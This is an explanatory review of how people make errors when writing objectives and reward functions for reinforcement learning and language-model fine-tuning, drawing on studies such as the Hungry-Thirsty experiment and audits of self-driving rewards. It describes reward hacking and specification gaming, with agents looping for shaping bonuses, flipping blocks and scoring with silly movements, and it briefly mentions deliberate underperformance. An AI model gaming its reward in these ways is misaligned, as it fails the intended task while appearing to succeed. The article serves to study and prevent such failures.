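# Human errors in writing objectives for learning systems, and what reduces them

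## What is an objective for a learning system, and what counts as an error in writing one?

A learning system is a computer program that gets better at a task through practice or examples, rather than by following steps a programmer wrote in advance. Its objective is a person's statement of what counts as doing well, written in a form that a machine can score. The objective can be a formula, a suite of tests, a list of criteria for a judge, or a second model that predicts what people like. Training adjusts the system until it scores well on the objective, whether or not that achieves what the person intended. When a system scores highly on the written objective but fails the intended one, researchers call this reward hacking.

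### Reinforcement learning and the sum of rewards

Objectives are easiest to study in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state (for a robot, its position in a building and what it is carrying) and takes an action, which leads to a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and one recorded run of states and actions is a trajectory. The designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) points out that the designer needs to know only how to rate attempts at the task, not how to solve it. This is much of the method's appeal, because the agent can become better at the task than any human teacher.

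The agent does not learn to maximize the reward at any one step. It learns to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole run, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Where chance plays a part, the agent maximizes the average return. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor keeps the sum finite when a run has no end and makes early rewards worth more than late ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the quicker route gives a slightly higher return. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts. Roy's rule of thumb is that the return covers roughly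 $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is about 100 steps at 0.99 and 10 at 0.9.

A small example shows how the best policy depends on the discounted sum of rewards. Suppose a delivery robot is standing at a customer's door. Handing over the parcel earns a reward of 8 and ends the run. To help the robot learn to reach the door, the designer has also added a reward of 1 for every step it spends there. Delivering earns far more on any single step, but at a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that never hands over the parcel collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The best policy is therefore to stand at the door forever. At a discount factor of 0.8, waiting forever is worth only 5, so the best policy is to deliver at once. The best policy changes at a discount factor of 0.875, which few people would guess from looking at the two rewards.

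*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards that language models generate, warns that in tasks that end, a bonus repeated at every step can favor longer runs or a delayed finish. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate this way, though it can still change which trajectories score best.

### Why designers add rewards, and when the additions are harmless

The designer of the delivery robot had a decent reason to add the bonus at the door. A reward for delivery alone is sparse, which means it is zero for almost every state and action. An agent that starts out acting roughly at random may go through many runs without a delivery, and runs that all score zero give it nothing to learn from. A dense reward gives feedback along the way. Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate steps so that the agent learns faster, and it often works. *Potential-Based Intrinsic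 Motivation* (2024) lists agents that play the video game Dota 2 among the successes of reward shaping.

It also has a long record of going wrong. The same paper describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding robot for moving toward a goal. The robot rode in small circles, repeatedly collecting the reward for approaching the goal, and never reached it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent circled, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and did not finish the race.

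One form of shaping is safe from this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add the following amount to the reward for each move from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$ without changing which policies are best:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The function $\Phi$ is the potential, a number that the designer assigns to each state according to how promising it looks. The proof rests on a cancellation. When the agent enters a state, it gains that state's potential times the discount factor. When it leaves one step later, it loses the full potential, but the loss comes a step later in the sum and so shrinks by the same factor. The two amounts are equal and opposite. Over a whole run everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which no policy can affect. (If the run ends, the potential of the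 final state has to be zero.)

Murphy's example is a soccer agent that gets an extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it, step away and touch it again. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus of 1 at every second step, this cycle is worth about 5.3 over a long run. If the extra reward instead comes from a potential of 1 at the ball and 0 away from it, arriving at the ball earns 0.9. Stepping away earns −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes a step later, so the cycle nets zero. Staying at the ball forever also nets zero, because each further step there earns −0.1. The agent still gets 0.9 when it arrives, which provides the early feedback that shaping is meant to give.

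Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of addition may make a worse policy score best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Much of the shaping used in practice lacks the theorem's guarantee. For example, the generated rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* leave out the discount correction and may include penalties for stagnation, so the paper does not claim that they preserve the best policy. The theorem also does not help if the original reward was wrong, because it preserves whichever policy was best under that reward.

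### How language models get their objectives

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. It learns what people consider a good answer mostly at a later stage, called fine-tuning. When developers fine-tune by reinforcement learning, the terms above still apply. In the simplest setup, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the model receives one reward when the response is complete. Developers get that reward in several ways.

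One is to collect human preferences. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a number $r$ that fits those choices. The usual assumption is

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so that equal scores mean an even split, a lead of 1 means that raters pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Nobody writes this objective down directly. People write the instructions to the raters, and the raters' choices supply the rest.

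Developers can do without raters when a program can check the answer. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs a set of tests. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that reward models built from preferences apply broadly but can be opaque, while checkable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even with a checkable answer, developers must still decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about style, consistency or length.

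For open-ended tasks, many developers now use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted. A rubric for medical questions might give five points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and two for avoiding jargon. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. It depends just as much on the rubric because, as *RubricCraft* (2026) observes, when a rubric serves as the reward, training also steers the model toward the rubric's defects.

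The most general kind of objective is a set of written principles. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced a method called constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a document that describes desirable and undesirable responses. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) shows how much work it takes to turn such a document into a numerical reward. Its software agents go through a constitution, pick out specific behaviors and turn them into rubric items. Items that mix distinct behaviors have to be split so that each behavior can have its own weight. Some principles are left out altogether. For example, the principle on deliberate underperformance is omitted because a single response cannot establish it without a baseline for what the model can do. The reward therefore covers only part of the constitution, though in this case at least the designers know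 which part is missing.

Developers usually also penalize the model for moving far from its state before fine-tuning. According to Murphy, training can overfit to the reward without this penalty. The practice suggests that few developers would trust any of these rewards under unlimited optimization.

### Three places for the fault to lie

When a trained system does the wrong thing, the designer may have written an objective that differs from what they wanted. The objective may instead have been right, but training failed to produce a policy that scores well on it. Or the system may have worked in the setting where the designer tested it, but was then used in a different one.

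An error in the objective is easy to confuse with a failure in training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, criticize the common practice of judging a learned reward by training a policy on it and observing the policy's behavior. If the policy behaves badly, the observer cannot tell whether the reward fails to match users' preferences or training failed to optimize the reward. If the policy behaves well, that is little evidence of what would happen in an even slightly different environment.

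When a reward is written by hand, the designer can roughly check whether the reward or the training is at fault by comparing the return of the intended behavior with that of the trained policy. Prompt delivery scores 8 and standing at the door scores 10, so training worked and the reward is wrong. If the robot had wandered off and scored 3, training would have failed, though the reward might still be bad. Better algorithms don't help with a bad reward and may hurt, because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would have missed.

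*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of the difference between test and use. An engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep to dirt paths where it can, off the grass. She tests it on ground that has only dirt and grass. In use, the robot comes to lava, which her reward does not penalize, and drives in. A reward with a lava penalty would have produced exactly the same behavior on Alice's test ground, so no amount of testing there could have shown her that the penalty was missing.

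Human errors in writing objectives are mismatches between what people want and what they write, or between the settings they test and the settings where the system is used. Failures of training are for algorithm designers to address.

### Slips, misconceptions and omissions

The same faulty line can have different causes. One is a slip, a momentary failure to write what one meant. For example, a designer who wants the agent to hurry intends a penalty of 0.1 per step but types a reward of 0.1. The designer will recognize the error as soon as someone points it out.

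A misconception is a stable wrong belief about what the notation means. Someone who believes that the agent goes for the largest single reward can reread the delivery robot's values of 8 and 1 repeatedly and find nothing to correct. According to Roy, designers find it unintuitive how rewards accumulate over time, how discounting affects them, and how their components compete. Even experts often write rewards whose best policy is not the behavior they wanted.

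An omission is a requirement the writer left out, either because they did not think of it or because they took it for granted. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. The designers had not required that the red block stay the right way up or that it sit over the blue one. Alice's missing lava penalty is also an omission, but it did not show until the setting changed.

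It is often impossible to tell from the text of a reward which kind of error produced it. The positive 0.1 could be a slip, or it could come from an engineer trained in control theory, where the convention is to write costs for the system to minimize. In that case it is a misconception and will turn up again in the engineer's next reward. The remedy should depend on the kind of error. A second reader or an automatic check may catch a slip, but someone with a misconception probably has to see what behavior the reward actually teaches. An omission is found only when somebody thinks of the missing case or runs into it.

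### Regret

The seriousness of an error depends on the behavior that results, and the usual measure is regret: how much true value people lose by optimizing the written reward instead of the intended one. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average return of a policy $\pi$ under the intended reward. In the simplest case regret is

$$J(\pi_{\text{intended}}) - J(\pi_{\text{written}})$$

where each policy is the best one for its own reward. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, scale this by the distance between the best and the worst return that any policy could get. If the best policy is worth 10 and the worst 2, and the written reward leads to a policy worth 6, the loss is 4 out of a possible 8, or 0.5.

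The regret a mistake causes can be far out of proportion to the size of the written mistake. Doubling every number in a reward function changes a lot of text but causes no regret, because it doesn't change how policies rank. Skalse and colleagues note that flipping the sign of a reward function whose numbers are all tiny barely changes those numbers but reverses the ranking of all policies. For the delivery robot, a discount factor of 0.87 leads to prompt delivery and no regret, while at 0.88 the robot never delivers.

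Regret also depends on both the reward and the setting. Alice's reward produces no regret on dirt and grass but a great deal near lava. Computing regret requires the intended reward in numerical form, which a working designer does not have. Experimenters therefore choose tasks with a known measure of success and use it to score the rewards people write.

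## What mistakes do reinforcement learning experts make when they write rewards?

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people the same toy task, with a known metric, and watched them write rewards for it. The study is still the most direct evidence of how trained people get rewards wrong.

They also surveyed 24 practitioners from two companies' research divisions and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at the result and changed the reward. Fifteen had started at least partly from a reward that someone else had written. To judge a reward, 18 watched the agent's behavior after training, but only two scored example trajectories, even though scoring takes little effort and, as with the delivery robot,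 can expose a faulty bonus before any training.

### The Hungry-Thirsty task

Booth and colleagues adapted their task from a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto. The agent moves around a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid with a few walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners change at random from one trained agent to the next. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent is not thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking works only at the water. An agent that is not thirsty has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so a good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back to the water.

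A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, which are the rewards for being, in order:

- hungry and thirsty
- hungry but not thirsty
- fed but thirsty
- fed and not thirsty

The task metric itself, written as a reward, is [0, 0, 1, 1].

The participants were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five research master's students and one postdoctoral researcher from four US research universities. To count as an expert, a person had to have researched reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a class that covered it in depth. Each participant had 55 minutes to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud while working. The software plotted the task metric and the return during training and showed where the agent spent its time. The first 12 participants struggled with the 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 got the smaller one.

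### How often the rewards were wrong

Booth and colleagues tested the submitted rewards with value iteration, which calculates a near-best policy directly from the rules of the environment by repeatedly updating the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Training new agents on the rewards would have mixed up bad rewards with bad training. They computed one policy from the participant's reward and discount factor and another from [0, 0, 1, 1], then ran each policy 100 times. If the two policies averaged the same number of fed steps, they counted the reward as valid for that layout.

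Of the 30 participants, 25 (83%) had a valid reward when food and water were in neighboring corners, but only 14 (47%) did when the two were in opposite corners (10 of 18 on the small grid and 4 of 12 on the large one). In the opposite-corner case, then, more than half of the participants wrote a reward whose best policy was not the behavior they wanted, even though the grids had at most 36 squares.

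Some of this is a failure of testing. Each new agent got a random layout, and four of the 12 possible layouts were the hard case, with food and water in opposite corners. A participant who trained four agents therefore had about a one-in-five chance of never seeing the hard case, much as Alice never tested her robot near lava, although the instructions said that the corners were random.

The incentives also complicate the result. Participants earned a $10 bonus if their combination of reward and algorithm ranked in the top ten for total performance when the researchers retrained it. A reward that trains agents quickly in most layouts but fails in a few might have been a sensible entry. Some of the invalid rewards counted in the 53% may therefore have come from participants who cared more about speed than validity.

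A wish for faster learning may also explain why 97% of participants added shaping. Every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1] without shaping, but many learn this task faster with it. Practitioners showed a similar preference in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), where 10 of 11 chose a dense reward over a sparse one when tuning a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft.

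### Why one participant's agent keeps drinking

Participant P25 reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward was 1 for fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. According to Booth and colleagues, the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the ranking of the four states is quite reasonable, since a thirsty agent cannot eat.

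A rough calculation shows why. An agent that drinks forever is always hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. Suppose instead that the food is $k$ steps away and the agent makes the trip. It earns 0.3 at the water and at each of the $k$ steps of the walk. It then eats until it becomes thirsty, which takes ten meals on average. Nine of them leave it fed and not thirsty, for a reward of 1 each, and the last leaves it fed but thirsty, for −0.35. The $k$ steps back cost 1 each, because the agent is now hungry and thirsty. The average reward per step is

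$$\frac{0.3(k+1) + 9 - 0.35 - k}{2k + 11} = \frac{8.95 - 0.7k}{2k+11}$$

On the small grid, the shortest distance between food and water is 3 steps and the longest is 9. At 3 steps, the agent earns 6.85/17 = 0.40 per step from the trip, which is more than it earns from drinking. At 9 steps, it earns 2.65/29 = 0.09 per step and does better if it never eats.

This calculation leaves out discounting and the 200-step limit, and it assumes that a drink always lasts through the current step. A more important assumption is that the agent never becomes thirsty on the way to the food. If it can, and turns back when it does, the averages fall to about 0.32 and −0.08. P25's reward is then barely right at 3 steps and already wrong at 4.

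P25 ranked the states in a workable order but chose values of the wrong size. The reward [−0.1, 0, −0.05, 1] keeps that order, and with it the 9-step trip earns about 0.28 per step in the simple calculation, compared with 0 for drinking. Removing the 0.3 would not have been enough, because with [−1, 0, −0.35, 1] the long trip still comes out slightly below zero. The −1 penalties on the nine steps home cancel the rewards from nine good meals. Participant P5 noticed this problem and said the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large, since the agent would incur it on the way back to the water.

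Most participants did not think about whole trips. In their transcripts, 83% said something that ranked states by how good they were, while about 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent would visit some states more often than others. Booth and colleagues call the neglect of accumulation the main cause of invalid rewards. (Knox and Stone had earlier found a similar short-sightedness in non-experts who rewarded agents by hand.)

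Ranking states is risky, but it often produces a usable reward. Of the 30 participants, 25 ranked states and 14 wrote rewards that were valid even in the hardest layouts, so at least nine did both. Participants who understood that rewards accumulate could still make mistakes. P23 explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's own reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], has this flaw and fails when food and water are in opposite corners. Knowing the principle is evidently easier than adding up the rewards for every layout, which participants had to do without help from the software.

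### Rewards that work with only one algorithm

A reward can have the right best policy and still be hard to learn from. People who tune a reward by trial and error see how it performs with the algorithm they happen to be using, and they may end up with a reward that suits that algorithm and few others. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting. Write $M(r, D)$ for the average task metric of agents trained with reward $r$ in a set of training setups $D$, where a setup is an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to the setups $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ such that

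$$M(r_1, D_1) > M(r_2, D_1) \quad \text{but} \quad M(r_1, D) < M(r_2, D)$$

where $D$ is the wider range of setups. In other words, $r_1$ wins where the designer tested it and loses overall.

To see how common this might be, they built rewards from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped those that obviously teach the agent to stay at the water. That left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state, and ranked the rewards by task metric. They then changed one setting, trained again and compared the new ranking with the first.

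Agreement was measured with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlations between rankings of rewards under discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 were 0.04 to 0.12. The correlation between rankings under two learning rates, which set how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates, was 0.11. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.11 means that the two rankings put about 55% of pairs of rewards in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

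The same reward could do very well in one setting and badly in another. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents were fed for an average of about 47 of 200 steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 at 0.99, across 1,000 training attempts.

The comparisons between discount factors mix two effects, though, because a new discount factor can also change which policy is best, as it did for the delivery robot. Many of the 5,196 rewards may not have been valid to begin with. Comparisons between learning rates are cleaner evidence, because the learning rate can't change the best policy. In separate experiments, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, 2024) also found that the best reward and the best algorithm settings often depend on each other, so neither can be fully tuned alone.

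Booth and colleagues also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (A2C, DDQN and PPO), using 107 rewards that study participants had tried and that were valid in the easy layouts. The correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With so few rewards, five of the six correlations are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and modest agreement could have gone undetected. PPO and A2C had the highest correlation, and the best reward for both was [0, 0, 1, 1].

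The study participants overfitted too, but the evidence is weaker. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had tried a better one but not submitted it. P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 28 fed steps per run with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 0.2. Dividing the second reward by 100 would leave its best policy unchanged, so the large numbers probably made learning harder.

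The criterion behind the 68% is loose. The researchers trained DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings instead of using the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen. They counted a participant as overfitting if any rejected reward beat the final one by 20,000 fed steps with any of the three algorithms. That total covers 5,000 runs, so the margin is only four steps per run. Participants had tried about four rewards each, so each had around nine chances to be counted as overfitting, and each score was an average over only ten training attempts.

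Such averages can be very noisy. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN in the first ten attempts and about 139,000 in 30 more. The researchers had chosen this reward for its extreme results, so some drop was likely, but the drop was more than four times the margin. By their stricter test, which compares averages over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) overfitted. Overfitting therefore seems common, but its rate is not well known.

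Tuning a reward with one algorithm matters most in research that compares algorithms, because a rival tested on the same reward starts at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues suggest writing two rewards, one that defines the task and another that helps the algorithm learn and is treated as one of its settings. P20 could then have changed the second reward as often as necessary without changing the first.

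### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Hungry-Thirsty is a toy task, and most of the participants were students. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined finished work by professionals. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten of them closely, usually with help from the papers' authors. They applied eight sanity checks to the rewards. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the others is a warning.

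| Sanity check | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward; none of the 8 they studied closely discussed a guarantee that this was harmless |
| Does it rank trajectories as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards put a crash above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | 9 of 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
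| Can the agent learn a loophole? | No catastrophic case; one racing car always tried to stay in the center of the track |
| Are outcomes missing? | No count |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers use trial and error? | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
| Is the description incomplete? | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping in these papers rewarded things like staying near the center of the lane, overtaking, and not changing lanes. These are decent rules of thumb, but a driver sometimes has to break them. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

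For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. One of the rewards came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per meter of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It takes away 2 points when the car is fully in the wrong lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a 1 km route at 60 km/h, the crash halfway scores

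$$500 + 3 - 2 - 0.00002 \approx 501$$

A successful drive scores 1,003 and the parked car scores 0. Wrecking the car costs less than a millimeter of progress.

Crashing is still not the best policy under this reward, because a car that can drive safely to the end gets twice as much as one that crashes halfway. The reward goes wrong when the agent cannot drive safely and should stay put. The calculations ignore discounting, which most of the papers used in training, but including it would hardly improve the CARLA reward. At a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a penalty 30 seconds away counts for about 5% of its full value. A fairer objection is that one of the seven failures was a racing video game, where nobody gets hurt, and excluding it leaves six failures out of eight.

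The two rewards that passed failed the next check, which asks how many crashes a reward would accept before it favored not driving at all. One of them, from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections, gives 0.8 for a successful turn, −10.1 for a crash halfway and −1 for waiting until time runs out. If $p$ is the chance of success, driving and waiting are equally good when

$$0.8p - 10.1(1-p) = -1$$

which gives $p$ = 0.835, or about five successful turns per crash. Since a turn is only about 20 meters long, this is one crash every 0.11 km. The strictest of the nine rewards would accept a crash every 1.02 km, roughly 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US. Comparing crashes per kilometer is a bit unfair to rewards written for intersections, where driving is at its most dangerous, but that hardly explains a factor of 2,000.

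Designers may have kept crash penalties low on purpose. If the penalty is high, an agent that still drives badly can correctly learn not to move, and then it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but argue that the true reward should reflect the risk people would tolerate, and that designers can start training with a smaller penalty and raise it as the driving improves.

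The designers of the driving rewards also overlooked how reward accumulates over time, as in P25's reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle. If the car loses a little reward for every moment without progress, a long wait can lower its total more than a crash would. In one 2019 reward that Knox and colleagues examined, each tenth of a second subtracts 0.1 and a collision subtracts 10, so waiting ten seconds loses as much reward as hitting the obstacle. Each penalty looks sensible by itself, and the problem appears only when someone multiplies the time penalty by the length of the wait.

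Omissions were also common. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications whose rewards leave out passenger comfort. They found that most designers add up terms for safety, progress and other goals, which does not settle what should happen when the goals conflict. Their sample overlaps with that of Knox and colleagues, so their findings are only partly independent. Abouelazm and colleagues also doubt that people can apply all eight sanity checks by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and call for automatic checks.

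### What later work adds

Nobody appears to have repeated the Hungry-Thirsty study with other experts or a more realistic task. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used the same grid world with 11 practitioners, who chose between existing rewards instead of writing their own. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) still relies on the 2021 and 2023 papers for the claim that even experts work by trial and error and make common mistakes. Those two papers share several authors, including Knox, so the direct evidence comes largely from one group of researchers.

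*muPRL* (2024), which catalogs real faults in reinforcement learning programs, provides some outside support. Its faults include rewards that do not account for everything the agent might do, which is the same omission error in ordinary software. The catalog also includes cases where designers rescaled rewards unnecessarily and made training worse.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found faults in rewards that many researchers use to measure progress, including those supplied with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both authors of the study, but a second check did not depend on training. Two hand-written policies, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place,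 scored about as well on the walking and crawling tasks. The fault therefore lay in the rewards, and a few minutes of trying out silly behaviors could have revealed it before anyone trained a robot on them.

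## Why do people misjudge what a reward will teach?

Most participants in the Hungry-Thirsty study ranked states from good to bad instead of adding up the reward an agent would collect over a whole run, although all of them had studied or used reinforcement learning. Researchers in psychology, accounting and machine learning have offered several explanations for this kind of error. Only one comes from experiments in which people rewarded a learning program. The others apply to reward design by analogy or assumption.

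### Reward as a message

A parent who gives a toddler candy for using the toilet probably expects the child to learn that using the toilet is correct, not that it is a good way to get candy. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked which of these lessons people have in mind when they teach. Their test relies on loops like the bicycle robot's, in which a learner returns to where it started with a positive total reward. Such a loop is harmless if the learner takes each reward as a message about its last step, but a learner that maximizes total reward will repeat the loop forever. If people expect the learner to maximize total reward, they should therefore avoid creating loops, or remove them once the learner starts to exploit them.

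A virtual dog started in the bottom left corner of a 3 × 3 grid and had to walk up two squares and right two squares to reach the house, keeping out of four garden squares. In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online watched 24 dogs take one step each. They responded to each step on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to treats (+1). They also judged which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to nothing. By those judgments, 36 of the 39 gave feedback that would give the dog a net reward for walking in at least one loop.

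Suppose a teacher gives 1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one. The dog can walk up twice, right, down twice through the garden, and left to the square where it began, earning 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, repeating this loop forever is worth 4.09, more than the 3.44 for walking straight home. (The participants' feedback for these six steps added up to 1.20 on average.) If the teacher gave only 0.5 for each correct step before the last, walking home would be worth 2.08 and the loop 0.57. This fix is easy, but it requires giving less praise for correct steps, which makes little sense to someone who thinks of praise as a judgment of the step.

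Fifteen participants did roughly what this teacher does. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which let a dog collect treats by pacing back and forth. This resembles how the experts ranked states by how good they are.

The wording of the scale made little difference. In a follow-up with 80 people, 36 of 40 created loops when the scale had only physical rewards and punishments, and 35 of 40 did when it had only praise and scolding. The problem eased somewhat over time, as people gradually reduced their rewards to a single dog that improved from day to day. The six-step loop was still worth 0.67 after two days of perfect performance. After seven, it was worth 0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although people still gave clearly positive feedback for correct steps along the way.

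The best evidence comes from three further studies of 180 people each, in which the learners responded to feedback. A third of the participants trained programs that treated feedback as a clue to the behavior the teacher had in mind. The others trained programs that maximized the return. Participants could teach either kind to stay on the path, but they had much more success getting the first kind to go into the house. The return-maximizing programs often circled on the path instead, and people were worse at training the programs that were better at maximizing reward. Simulated teachers that rewarded only the arrival and punished mistakes could teach every program. Yet participants did not reduce their rewards for intermediate steps more when the learner was exploiting those rewards than when it was not.

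These participants were laypeople who thought about dogs or, in one study, a four-year-old boy. They assumed, fairly sensibly, that the learner would look for the meaning of a reward. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that carries a message to work as well as a harmful one. Researchers who write reward functions know that the agent will not look for a message, so this explanation applies to them only if the habit of treating rewards as messages survives their training. Ho and colleagues note that loops are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning, but they did not test such people. A learner that did treat rewards as messages might still misinterpret them, because people do not teach like idealized reasoners, as *Using Machine Teaching to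 Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) points out.

### Human feedback suits short-sighted learners

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, ran earlier experiments that come closer to reward design. People trained a simulated robot to find water 19 moves from its start in a grid of 30 squares, pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. The program fitted a model to these key presses and used the model as its reward function, so the trainers were in effect writing it by hand. Different groups trained robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1.

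Robots that maximized only the immediate reward did best, and success fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 reward functions that people produced, 35 (83%) contained a loop with a positive total reward. Each group had only seven to ten people, but the difference between the extremes was far too large to be due to chance. Knox and Stone found the same pattern in saved rewards from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 reward functions led to the worst possible performance. However, those people had trained a program that maximized only the immediate reward, and they might have given different rewards to one that also counted future rewards.

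Much of the trouble comes from trainers giving too much positive reward. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, including eight whose programs could not clear ten lines in a game of Tetris. At a discount factor of 0.99, an average reward of 0.5 per step, which looks like mild encouragement, adds up to about 50 for a robot that never finishes. The robot loses all of that future reward if it reaches the water, because doing so ends the run.

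The two sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether people adapt, but their findings can both be true. Knox and Stone found that most trainers of the far-sighted robots gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. Ho and colleagues found that people whose learners exploited the rewards for correct steps did not cut those rewards any more than other people did. A robot that circles makes more mistakes and so receives more punishment, even if the trainer always judges each kind of step the same way.

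### Mistaking the measure for the goal

A company that wants satisfied customers may pay its managers according to survey scores, and the managers may then start to care about the scores instead of the customers. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) use the term surrogation for acting as though a measure were the thing it stands for. In two experiments, they found that people surrogated more when their pay depended on one measure of a goal than when it depended on several. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same researchers found that people surrogated less when they had chosen the strategy themselves. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not have this effect.

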